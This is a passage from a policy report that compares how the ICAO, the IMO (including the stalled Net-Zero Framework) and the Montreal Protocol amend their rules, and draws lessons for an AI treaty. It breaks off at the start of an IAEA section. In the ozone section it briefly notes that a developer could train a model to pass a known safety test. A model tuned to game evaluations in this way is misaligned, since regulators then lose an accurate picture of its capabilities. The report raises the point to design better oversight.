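The weak result for outside advice is more surprising, because experts ought to notice first when a rule is out of date. It doesn't show that their advice is useless, because the study recorded only whether a treaty provided for a committee or public participation, not whether anyone listened. The study also could not count advice from independent panels such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Advice clearly mattered in at least one case, when computer models from a European air pollution programme were the starting point for talks on a 1985 protocol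 that cut sulphur emissions by 30%. But the result suggests that writing an advisory committee into an AI treaty will not by itself keep the rules current.

The study also does not count changes made without an amendment. The members of the Inter-American sea turtle convention have not amended it since it was signed in 1996, but they have passed many resolutions that add to it. An AI body could do much of its updating through resolutions too.

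### Agreements with an end date

Security treaties may behave differently from environmental ones. When one state stays outside a pesticide ban, the ban is weaker, but the other states can usually still gain from keeping it. If a state stays outside a limit on a military technology, its rivals may decide that the limit is too risky to keep. The 1977 convention against the hostile use of techniques that modify the environment, which Laurens and colleagues discuss, comes close to AI in this respect. States have never updated it, although new techniques have appeared.

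Koremenos's 2005 test of treaty time limits does include security, because its random sample covered all the main areas of international relations. Besides the effect of uncertainty, Koremenos found that states set time limits more often when they were more averse to risk, and less often when a limit was burdensome to use.

*Design in Context* (2014) reanalysed these data to account for whether the states already had agreements with each other, which the original test had left out. States that did were more likely to set a time limit, and less likely to include an exit clause or let a third party settle disputes. The effect of uncertainty also depended partly on this history. States may therefore need some experience of working together before they see an expiry date as an ordinary precaution. This complicates any prediction for AI, where uncertainty is high but the leading states have few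 agreements on the subject.

A time limit may also help states reach the first agreement sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) used a random sample of agreements and found that states took twice as long to negotiate those without an end date as those with one. This agrees with Fearon's argument about lasting terms, though the most important subjects may both require permanent rules and take longer to settle. Delay would be a problem for AI because the assumptions behind a draft can go out of date during the negotiations.

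### Treaties and bodies that went quiet

States had never formally changed 230 of the 371 treaties in Laurens and colleagues' sample. Some may have needed no change, others may have been deadlocked, and in some cases the members may have lost interest. Laurens cites the political scientist Thomas Gehring's view that states began to give treaties their own standing bodies after bad experiences with "sleeping treaties" that had none.

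Whole organisations can also die or turn into "zombies", which still exist on paper but do little. Julia Gray (2018) and Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) have studied these outcomes in international institutions. Laurens and colleagues left them out of their analysis. Researchers who include them have to be careful about what they call a death. Koremenos objected to one study of how long agreements last because it ignored how long states had meant them to last, and an agreement that expires on schedule hasn't failed.

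Researchers who study only the institutions that survived will overrate whatever those institutions have in common, an error called survivorship bias. Suppose states create 20 bodies whose rules are easy to amend. Ten collapse after a powerful member loses a vote and leaves, while the other ten are still updating their rules decades later. A historian who studied only the surviving ten would conclude that easy amendment always works, when it had failed half the time. The technical bodies most often proposed as models for AI, such as those for shipping and nuclear inspection, are all survivors. Their histories can show how a rule was changed and who resisted, but not how many bodies with similar rules collapsed.

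## Case history: aviation and shipping rules that change without ratification

For decades, two United Nations agencies have written binding rules for new technical problems without asking governments to ratify each one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for international flights, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets them for ships. In both, a new rule normally takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. The IMO has also had a serious failure. Its members approved a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025, but have since postponed adopting it twice.

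### How the aviation council makes rules

The Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, gives a Council of 36 states, elected by an Assembly of all 193 members, the power to set standards. Article 37 lists the subjects these can cover, such as airworthiness and the licensing of crew, and adds any other matter of safety, regularity or efficiency in air navigation that may seem appropriate from time to time. The Council adopts the standards under Article 54 and labels them annexes to the convention.

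Under Article 90, two-thirds of the Council, or 24 states, must vote for an annex or an amendment to one. The Council then sends the text to every member, and a government that does nothing counts as agreeing. The text takes effect after three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all members (currently 97) register disapproval before then.

Under Article 38, a state that cannot or will not follow a standard may depart from it, but must notify ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own practice. If the standard has been amended, the state must do this within 60 days. The Council must then tell all the other members. Suppose the Council requires stronger cockpit doors and one country's airlines need three more years to fit them. The country reports the difference and remains a member in good standing. But under Article 33, other states need not recognise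 its airworthiness certificates unless its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards, so its airlines could lose access to foreign airports if the difference is large enough.

Letting states notify differences makes the standards less binding than the voting rule suggests, and the system relies on states to report their own shortcomings. But states can accept majority decisions more easily because no government has to follow a standard it finds unworkable. An AI body could copy the arrangement. If a country's developers skipped a required safety test, the other members would learn of it and could restrict those developers' models. These restrictions would be harder to enforce than in aviation, where a state can refuse to let an aircraft land, because anyone can copy a model whose weights are public.

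### Hijackers and the security annex

ICAO's *Annex 17- Security* remarks that the delegates at Chicago in 1944 could hardly have foreseen hijacking. The open-ended last item in Article 37 let the Council write rules about it without changing the founding treaty.

ICAO's Assembly called for action in 1968, and a committee on unlawful interference with aircraft followed in April 1969. ICAO counted 118 unlawful seizures of civil aircraft in 1969 and 1970. Its members held an extraordinary Assembly on security in June 1970 and received draft standards for comment in December 1972. The Council adopted the standards as Annex 17 on 22 March 1974, almost four years after the extraordinary Assembly.

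Two treaties that needed ratification were faster than the annex. States concluded a convention against hijacking in The Hague in December 1970, and it entered into force ten months later. A convention against sabotage and other attacks on aircraft, concluded in Montréal in September 1971, took 16 months. The comparison is imperfect because each treaty needed only ten ratifications and bound only the states that joined, whereas the annex covered every member that did not report a difference. A 1963 treaty on crimes aboard aircraft had also taken six years to enter into force. Still, ratification is not always the slow part. In the middle of a crisis, states agreed that hijacking was a crime more quickly than they settled what every airport should do about it.

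ICAO partly filled the gap with guidance. It published a security manual in November 1971, more than two years before the binding standards. An AI body could similarly issue provisional advice on testing for a new danger while its members argue over the standard.

Amending the annex has been quicker than creating it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council rapidly approved changes. Some of them also cover domestic flights, which is unusual for an organisation concerned with international ones. Amendment 18 was more routine. ICAO's security panel met to discuss it in June 2021, and the Council adopted it the next spring. The Council set it to take effect on 18 July 2022, except for any part that a majority of members disapproved (ICAO, 2022).

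The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, and typically needs about two years to get from a first proposal to adoption. Standards can take effect later still. According to Freight News, the ICAO Council's certification standards for remotely piloted aircraft apply from 26 November 2026, and they leave passenger-carrying drones to future work. Once ICAO has published such a date, it needs another amendment to change it, which the United States complained about to the ICAO Assembly in *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*.

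ICAO's procedure removes the wait for ratification, but drafting and consultation still take two years. An AI body that copied it exactly would be too slow for a technology that can go from failing a test to passing it in eight months. It would need standing permission to change some numbers faster, perhaps through its staff or a small committee. States might also refuse to delegate as much as they did in 1944. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which looks for models for AI oversight, notes that formal treaty commitments were easier to obtain at the end of the Second World War than now.

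### How shipping stopped waiting for ratification

The IMO, which came into existence in 1958, started with the slower method. Under the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea, for which it became responsible, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had formally accepted it. Members adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but according to the IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

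The rule became harder to satisfy as more states joined the convention. If a treaty needs 15 states to enter into force and its membership then grows to 90, an amendment needs 60 acceptances, four times as many as the treaty itself did. An amendment could fail even if no government opposed it, because too many were busy with other matters.

In 1974 the members gave up on amending the old convention and wrote a new one that included all the stalled changes. According to the maritime law service i-law, it entered into force on 25 May 1980, so the 1966 changes took about fourteen years to become binding.

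The 1974 convention treats a government's silence on an amendment as acceptance, rather than as rejection as before. An amendment to most of its technical annexes counts as accepted two years after members receive it, though the IMO's safety committee can shorten this to as little as one year. The amendment fails only if more than a third of member governments object, or if the objecting governments own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Most of the convention's 58 amendments went through by this process, known as tacit acceptance.

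The before-and-after comparison is better evidence than averages across hundreds of treaties that procedure matters, because the organisation, the subject and most of the members stayed the same while the procedure changed. One weakness is that by 1973 some governments may have ignored the latest amendments because they expected a new convention, but that can't explain why the amendments of the 1960s also stalled.

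According to the IMO, amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to enter into force under tacit acceptance, but the timing in i-law's list varies more. Amendments from May 2016, November 2016, June 2017 and May 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020, three and a half years after the earliest of them. A shared start date presumably helps shipyards and owners, who can prepare for one set of changes at a time. AI developers would probably ask for the same arrangement, and an AI body that agreed would lose much of the speed it had gained from tacit acceptance.

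Tacit acceptance also doesn't extend to the IMO's own constitution. In November 1993 its Assembly adopted amendments that enlarged its governing council, and two-thirds of the members had to accept them. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, the amendments entered into force on 7 November 2002, about nine years later. The IMO could update technical rules, such as those on lifeboats, several times in that period.

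### Who can block a change

MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships, allows both tacit acceptance and explicit acceptance, in which states must actively accept a change. Its members have routinely used tacit acceptance. Annex VI, on air pollution, has 108 parties, according to ENGINE's *The Week in Alt Fuels* (2026). Thommessen's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* reports that they hold 97% of the world's merchant fleet by gross tonnage. These figures help determine what it takes to stop an amendment that the parties have already adopted.

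| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| What each state must do | Object in writing within ten months, or it is taken to agree | Accept in writing, usually after approval at home |
| Number of parties that can stop the change | 36 that object | 37 that do nothing |
| Share of world tonnage that can stop it | 50% that objects | Just over 47% that does nothing |
| Entry into force | 16 months after adoption | No fixed date |

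The thresholds are almost the same in both columns, but different parties benefit when governments are slow, divided or reluctant to be seen taking sides.

ENGINE reports that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together account for 46.5% of the world's deadweight tonnage. Deadweight measures what a ship can carry, while the blocking rule counts gross tonnage, which measures its volume, so the following is only a rough example. Under tacit acceptance, these three states and one more party with 3.5% of the fleet could overrule the other 104 parties and block an amendment if all four objected in writing. Under explicit acceptance, no one would need to object. If the three did nothing, the remaining parties would hold 50.5% of world tonnage, and the amendment would fail if one more party with slightly over half a percent also did nothing.

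The tonnage rule gives a veto to the states whose cooperation is needed, but tonnage is a crude measure of that, since many of the ships on those three registers have foreign owners. An AI treaty could count computing power instead of tonnage. A country that hosted more than half of the computing power could then block amendments alone, even if foreign companies owned the data centres on its territory.

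### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from shipping by or around 2050. They planned to reach it mainly through the Net-Zero Framework, a new chapter in Annex VI for ships above 5,000 gross tonnage. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* describes how it would work. Each ship would have two targets for the emissions intensity of its fuel, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units" by paying into a fund run by the IMO, and a ship that beat the stricter target would earn surplus units. The fund would reward ships that used fuels with zero or near-zero emissions. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

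In April 2025, members voted 63 to 16 to approve the draft for later adoption, a step that needed only a simple majority (UCL, *IMO MEPC 83 readout*, 2025). Many states abstained, and the United States did not attend. Adoption, planned for a special session in October, needed two-thirds of the parties present and voting.

The United States came to that session to stop the framework. President Trump called it a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and said that his country would not adhere to it, according to DieselNet (2025). A state can opt out of an IMO rule, but UCL points out that ships serving that state would still face the rule in other countries' ports. This enforcement makes shipping rules hard to evade, and it gave the United States a reason to fight the framework before it was adopted.

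Midweek, the United States asked the members to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance. Saudi Arabia supported the request, and both argued that a slower procedure suited such a divided membership. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports the replies. Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", India called the existing procedure crucial, and the chair found that a majority wanted to keep it. China, which had supported the framework the day before, seemed to favour explicit acceptance. The drafting group left both options in the text, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

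The request mattered partly because the draft set fixed dates, starting with a first monitoring year in 2028. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, warns in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that under explicit acceptance some duties might have been due before the rule that created them was in force. Two academics writing in Lloyd's List's *What are the procedural options for the Net-Zero Framework?* call the likely result a "zombie", a framework that members would have adopted but that would probably never have taken effect. They think opponents would have found this more elegant than voting the framework down.

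The members never voted on the acceptance procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. According to ENGINE, 15 countries that had voted for the draft in April voted for the delay, including China, India and Panama, and another ten abstained, including Greece and Japan. If the vote on adoption had split the same way, the framework would have received 46% of the votes, far short of two-thirds. Some of the 57 may have wanted more time rather than the framework's defeat, so support for the framework could have been higher.

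Countries still disagreed after a year of talks. Schuler reports that in September 2026, 38 countries spoke for keeping the carbon price and the revenue mechanism, and 17, mostly oil producers, spoke against. Algeria, Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Somalia and the United Arab Emirates had jointly opposed the framework in a submission that the United States backed, according to Sea and Job. Liberia, which had supported the draft, proposed replacing most of the fund with units that ships could trade among themselves.

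On 4 December 2026 the members put off adoption again. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework. The members did agree on a three-page outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline starts with a single emissions target in place of two and adds a way for companies to comply by investing in clean shipping projects. The earliest date for entry into force is now 2029.

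### Did tacit acceptance fail?

These delays arose before adoption, so they were not a failure of the IMO's tacit acceptance procedure, which applies only afterward. Adoption needs a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority can adjourn a session, so opponents who could not defeat the framework could still postpone it.

But tacit acceptance may have made adoption harder. Under explicit acceptance, a reluctant government can vote for a rule and then quietly not ratify it. When silence counts as consent, the adoption vote is nearly the last chance to stop a rule easily, so opponents have reason to concentrate their effort there. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* notes that supporters also risked a narrow win that lacked authority, and that states with more than half of the world's tonnage could have overturned it in writing.

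Another explanation is that states never meant this procedure for changes that redistribute money. Several governments had argued before the October session that a fund went beyond MARPOL's scope. The IMO's lawyers advised that MARPOL could include one if the parties decided to, according to BIMCO. Several delegations raised the objection again in November 2026, arguing that any system of mandatory contributions falls outside Annex VI, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports. The American delegation reportedly said that the IMO is not the World Bank and exists to administer maritime safety, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026). That description is too narrow, since the IMO has regulated pollution for decades and already has rules on ships' energy efficiency, although none of those rules collects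 billions of dollars.

The members had bundled the framework with three uncontroversial amendments to the same annex, including stricter limits on air pollution in the North-East Atlantic, so the October adjournment stopped all four. DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* records that the regular committee adopted the North-East Atlantic limits the next spring. The framework had still not been adopted. Like the framework, the limits impose costs on shipowners, but they set up no fund. The procedure therefore still worked for ordinary rules under the same treaty, within months of the failure. But one regional measure that hardly anyone opposed is a small sample, and it differs from the framework in much more than the lack of a fund.

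The dispute is also about more than the transfer of money. Oil producers sell around 300 million tonnes of fuel to ships each year, by the two academics' estimate, and would lose sales under strict fuel targets even if nobody paid into a fund. The United States wants compliance to be voluntary, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026), and a voluntary rule would remove the binding targets as well as the fund. The second explanation is therefore closer to the truth than the first, but it should be broader. Tacit acceptance works while no powerful state expects to lose much from a change, whether through a large transfer of money or a threat to a major industry. The talks in 2027 may help show which of these matters more. If the members drop the fund and the United States still resists binding targets, the transfer of money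 was not the main obstacle.

The broader lesson is discouraging for AI. An amendment that updated a list of safety tests would resemble the lifeboat rules, but one that stopped a country's leading company from training its next model would be more like the Net-Zero Framework, even with no fund attached. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote by saying that a split would complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). An AI inspectorate would depend even more on the goodwill of outvoted states.

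The founders of an AI institution could still avoid some of the IMO's trouble. The treaty could make tacit acceptance the only procedure for amending technical annexes, so that nobody could reopen the choice of procedure in the week of a vote. Founders could also put fees and compensation funds in a separate agreement with its own voting rule, and have members vote on each amendment separately. A dispute over money would then not hold up a safety test that everyone wanted.

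## Case history: ozone limits revised on expert advice

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, release ozone-destroying chlorine there. The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987) limits how much of these and similar chemicals its members, called parties, may produce and use. Since 1990, the parties have revised these limits at seven meetings, mostly to tighten them, and amended the treaty itself at five. Some of these changes ended whole lines of business, so they went much further than most of the shipping rules that governments accept by not objecting.

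### Two procedures

An adjustment changes the amount or timing of a limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers. Under Article 2, all parties must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the adjustment needs the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Once adopted, it binds every party, normally six months after the United Nations notifies them. No party can opt out of an adjustment, whereas Australia opted out of new listings under the Stockholm Convention.

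Suppose 150 developing countries and 48 industrial countries vote. The developing countries could supply the 132 votes needed for a two-thirds majority by themselves. But the adjustment would also need votes from 25 industrial countries, so 24 of them could block it. This gives each group a veto without giving one to any single country. An AI treaty could divide its members in the same way, into states that develop frontier models and states that don't, but the first group might be very small. If it had only two members, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

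Bélanger and Morin found no treaty that states had amended under a majority rule this strong. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol are not quite a counterexample, because the parties must seek consensus first and may adopt an adjustment without outvoting anyone. But a government that knows it could lose a vote has more reason to compromise.

Adjustments take effect fairly quickly, after about eight months in the two cases here. The parties adopted one set in London on 29 June 1990, and it entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records another set, adopted on 7 December 1995 and in effect from 5 August 1996. In the second case, two months passed before the United Nations sent out the notice. Including the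 six months' warning required before adoption, a party needs at least about 14 months to turn a formal proposal into a binding limit.

Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties adopted the latest one in Kigali in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026) reports that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026, so 22 remained outside after ten years. The drafters thus made it easy to change the limits on chemicals already covered but harder to add new ones.

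### From halving CFCs to banning them

The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to 50% of the 1986 level. The parties replaced that limit twice in just over five years.

| Meeting | What scientists had found | Limit on CFC use in industrial countries, as a share of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers still disagreed about its cause | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
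| London, June 1990 | Measurements had tied the hole to CFCs, and a 1988 review had found ozone losses over the northern middle latitudes | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | The 1991 assessment had found losses at middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people are outdoors more | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The first version would have let a country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 keep using 50,000 tonnes a year indefinitely. Under the third version, it could use 25,000 tonnes in 1994 and none from 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. Producers could still make some CFCs for developing countries, which had more time to stop using them. That allowance fell to 80% of its late-1990s level in 2003, 50% in 2005, 15% in 2007 and zero in 2010. The parties had agreed on the ban within three years of the first version,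 but it took 23 years to take full effect.

In each case new evidence came before the tighter limit, which suggests that the assessments mattered. But the costs of compliance were changing too. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and the treaty had given chemical companies a reason to develop replacements. The sequence alone can't show how far the parties would have tightened the limits in response to the science if replacements had been slow to arrive.

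The 1987 text also scheduled the 50% cut to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, who together accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. An AI treaty could schedule a stricter testing requirement in the same way, so that it would take effect even if the parties deadlocked.

### The assessment panels

Article 6 requires the parties to review their limits at least every four years and to convene expert panels beforehand. Three panels now do this work, one on atmospheric science, one on the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and one on technology and economics. None has a vote on the limits.

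Hundreds of experts help write and review the science panel's assessment, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Its four co-chairs come from the University of York, the University of Rwanda and two US government agencies, NOAA and NASA. NOAA's timetable for the 2026 edition allows almost a year between the second drafts and the full report. Authors delivered their second drafts in January, outside reviewers read them in April, and papers had to be accepted by a journal by 1 June to be cited. The panel met in July to settle the summary, and the full report is due on 31 December.

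Even the newest paper in the report will therefore be seven months old when the parties receive it. That hardly matters for a gas that stays in the air for decades. An AI assessment on the same schedule could describe models that developers had already replaced. The ozone panel can report faster through the parties' annual meetings, where its co-chairs raise emerging scientific issues, as WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) explains. A panel on AI, such as the one the United Nations has set up, would need to rely on such short updates much more than on its main report.

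The technology panel is harder to staff. It has to tell governments whether a hospital or a refrigerator factory can manage without a chemical, and the people who know this mostly work for companies that make or use the chemical. Its technical committees therefore include engineers from industry alongside academics, officials and consultants. Governments nominate the members, who serve as individuals and may not take instructions from whoever nominated them. Under rules the parties adopted in 2012, members must disclose their interests every year and may have to withdraw from a question in which they have a conflict.

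Members' opposing interests are probably a stronger safeguard than disclosure. If a committee is asking whether a foam factory can give up CFCs, an engineer whose employer sells CFCs has a reason to say no, and one whose employer sells the replacement has a reason to say yes. Each knows enough to catch the other exaggerating. AI developers compete with one another, but they all sell the product that a regulator might restrict, so they could easily have the same interest in whether a safety test is judged feasible. An AI panel would need members with a commercial or professional reason to find the test feasible, perhaps from firms that sell testing. It would also have to keep some tests secret from members who work for developers, because a developer can train a model to pass a test it knows about, whereas a chemical company gains no such advantage from seeing a draft.

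The panel also reviews exemptions one at a time. A government that wants to keep using a banned chemical must nominate each use. For CFCs, the use had to have no feasible substitute and be either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Asthma inhalers were the main example. A committee examines each nomination and recommends an amount, and the parties decide. The exemption lapses after a limited period unless the parties renew it, so the user has to keep proving that it is needed. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, lists a report on nominations for the pesticide methyl bromide from as recently as 2024.

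Governments follow the panel's advice less closely on funding. The panel estimated that helping developing countries comply in 2027–2029 would cost between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. That is 41% to 57% of the estimate, although the Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate.

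The same meeting cut back the panel's work. The committees on methyl bromide and on foams will report only every two years unless the parties need more, and some technical meetings will take place in person less often. International bodies seldom shrink a task because it is nearly finished, but the parties did so here by an ordinary decision.

### Money and votes for developing countries

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because the 1987 text offered too little financial and technical help. They had 35% of the world's population, and their use of CFCs could have grown enough to cancel out everyone else's cuts. Negotiators had discussed funding before 1987, but the London revisions of 1990 came about partly because the two countries had refused to join, as Laurens and colleagues recount.

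The London amendment created a permanent mechanism to pay for the transition, now known as the Multilateral Fund. According to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, an executive committee manages the fund, and the World Bank and three United Nations agencies carry out most of the projects. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

Developing countries also gained power over later changes to the limits, which would shape how they industrialised. Under the original rule, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of countries, and those countries had to account for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, so the biggest users could block it together. The London amendment (text published by the Ozone Secretariat) replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries.

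Like the proposal that shipping negotiators failed to agree on in 2025 and 2026, the fund attaches a transfer of money to an environmental rule. But the ozone fund's three-year budget is less than a tenth of what analysts expected the shipping charge to raise in a single year, and the money comes from governments instead of a levy on companies. The treaty's preamble also says that the sum needed is predictable, because accountants can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Nobody could estimate as confidently the cost of compensating a country for not training a frontier model, since the country would be giving up unknown economic and military advantages.

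### A wider mandate at Kigali

Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because the treaty was phasing out older chemicals and air conditioning and refrigeration were spreading. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of negotiations, which ended after an all-night session in Kigali.

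The parties agreed to cut HFCs by 80–85% on different schedules. Industrial countries began in 2019 and must finish by 2036. Most developing countries began in 2024 and have until 2045, and a smaller group starts in 2028 and has until 2047. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the science panel's estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

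The Kigali Amendment is one of the clearest cases of states widening a technical body's mandate. It extended an ozone treaty to gases that do not deplete ozone. The parties could justify this legally because the 1985 convention behind the protocol describes adverse effects broadly, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The practical reasons were at least as strong, since the same industries made the new gases, the same national offices could license them, and the parties already had a fund and a panel that understood refrigeration.

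The case also shows how a rule can create the next problem. A limit on the computing used to train AI models might push developers towards methods that use less computing in training and more when the model runs. An AI body would then have to regulate those methods too, which would require amending its founding treaty if the treaty covered only training. HFCs were in use for more than two decades, including seven years of negotiation, before the parties limited them, and an AI body would have to act faster.

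### What the reports missed

Parties report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air, without inspecting factories. In 2018 they reported that CFC-11, one of the banned gases, was declining too slowly for everyone to have stopped making it. They traced much of the excess to north-eastern China, with help from stations downwind in South Korea and Japan. According to Axios' *UN report* (2023), the emissions then fell significantly, and the ozone layer was back on course to recover within four decades.

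Such checks work only where measurements are taken, and the ground network that tracks the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), which cites the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In November 2026 the parties discussed new stations for regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. The panels also told the meeting that measured levels of HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, still did not match what countries reported. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily.

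Governments also need a long record to tell whether the treaty is working. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in area since 1979, mainly because of unusually strong winds around the pole. A government that looked at either year alone would badly misjudge the trend. In its 2022 assessment, the science panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over Antarctica and earlier elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

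The treaty's definition of "production" creates a more awkward problem. Article 1 excludes feedstocks, the chemicals that a factory uses up entirely in making something else. The exemption rested on the assumptions that only about 0.5% of feedstock would escape into the air and that feedstock production would decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical loss at 3.6%, and production has been rising. If this continues, they estimate, the ozone layer at middle latitudes will recover about seven years later. At the assumed leakage rate, the exemption would have delayed recovery by only about a year compared with no leakage, according to MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*.

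The Montreal Protocol is one of the most adaptable treaties, but its exemption for feedstocks is hard to change. The parties reviewed exemptions for inhalers and pesticides use by use, while giving feedstocks a blanket exemption with no expiry date. Adjustments cover the amount and timing of cuts, so changing the definition that exempts feedstocks would probably require an amendment. The drafters of an AI treaty might exempt models that a company uses only internally, assuming that such models can do little harm. If so, the drafters should state that assumption in the treaty, specify what measurement would refute it, and let the exemption lapse unless members renew it.

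### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were not ready in 1987, although people usually explain the Montreal Protocol's success by saying that substitutes existed, few companies made the chemicals, and scientists could measure the harm. HFC-134a, which became a standard refrigerant, was not yet on the market, and companies began selling it once they knew that limits were coming. Some uses, such as fire suppression in aircraft, still lack a fully satisfactory alternative. The limits were bearable because a chemical company that lost a product could sell the replacement to the same customers.

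Frontier AI also has substitutes for some uses. A hospital that wants help reading scans may do as well with a narrow system as with a frontier model. But a government that wants the most capable AI for military or scientific reasons has no substitute, and restrictions on the most dangerous models would affect precisely this kind of buyer.

AI and CFCs are more alike in their number of producers. Only a small group of companies can train the most capable models, just as a small group made most CFCs, so a regulator would know where to start. This similarity may not last if training keeps getting cheaper. Shutting down a developer also would not end the supply of a model whose weights are public, because anyone can copy it, whereas new CFCs have to be manufactured.

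AI compares least well with ozone on measurement. CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a station in one country can detect a violation in another, whereas a secret training run leaves no comparable trace. Outsiders can spot large data centres from their buildings and power lines, but they can learn little this way about what a model inside can do. There is also no agreed measure of harm from AI that the members could watch from year to year, as they watch the ozone hole. An AI body would have to get most of its evidence from inspections and from developers, so it would depend on the cooperation of the parties it was checking.

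A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage to ozone now as it did in 1987, so the parties could keep lowering the limit for decades without rechecking how much harm a tonne did. A compute threshold for AI is not stable in this way, because a given amount of computing produces a more capable model each year.

The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, so ten tonnes of a chemical with a weight of 0.1 count as one tonne. Article 2 lets the parties adjust these weights without ratification. An AI treaty could similarly weight computing by how efficiently developers use it. If a new training method needed half as many operations to reach the same capability, each operation would count double, and the limit would still correspond to the same capability without a change to the treaty's text. These weights would be harder to agree on than those for chemicals because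 developers keep their best methods secret. A panel could set them only if it had the right to see those methods.

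## Case history: nuclear inspection after Iraq's hidden programme

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 partly as a bank for nuclear fuel, but it became an inspectorate instead. They have never amended the list of functions in its founding treaty. The agency took on new work through later agreements. After its inspectors learned in 1991 that they had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, it took on more by reading its existing powers more broadly. Many people have proposed an "IAEA for AI", and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defends the analogy against its critics.

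### From fuel bank to inspectorate

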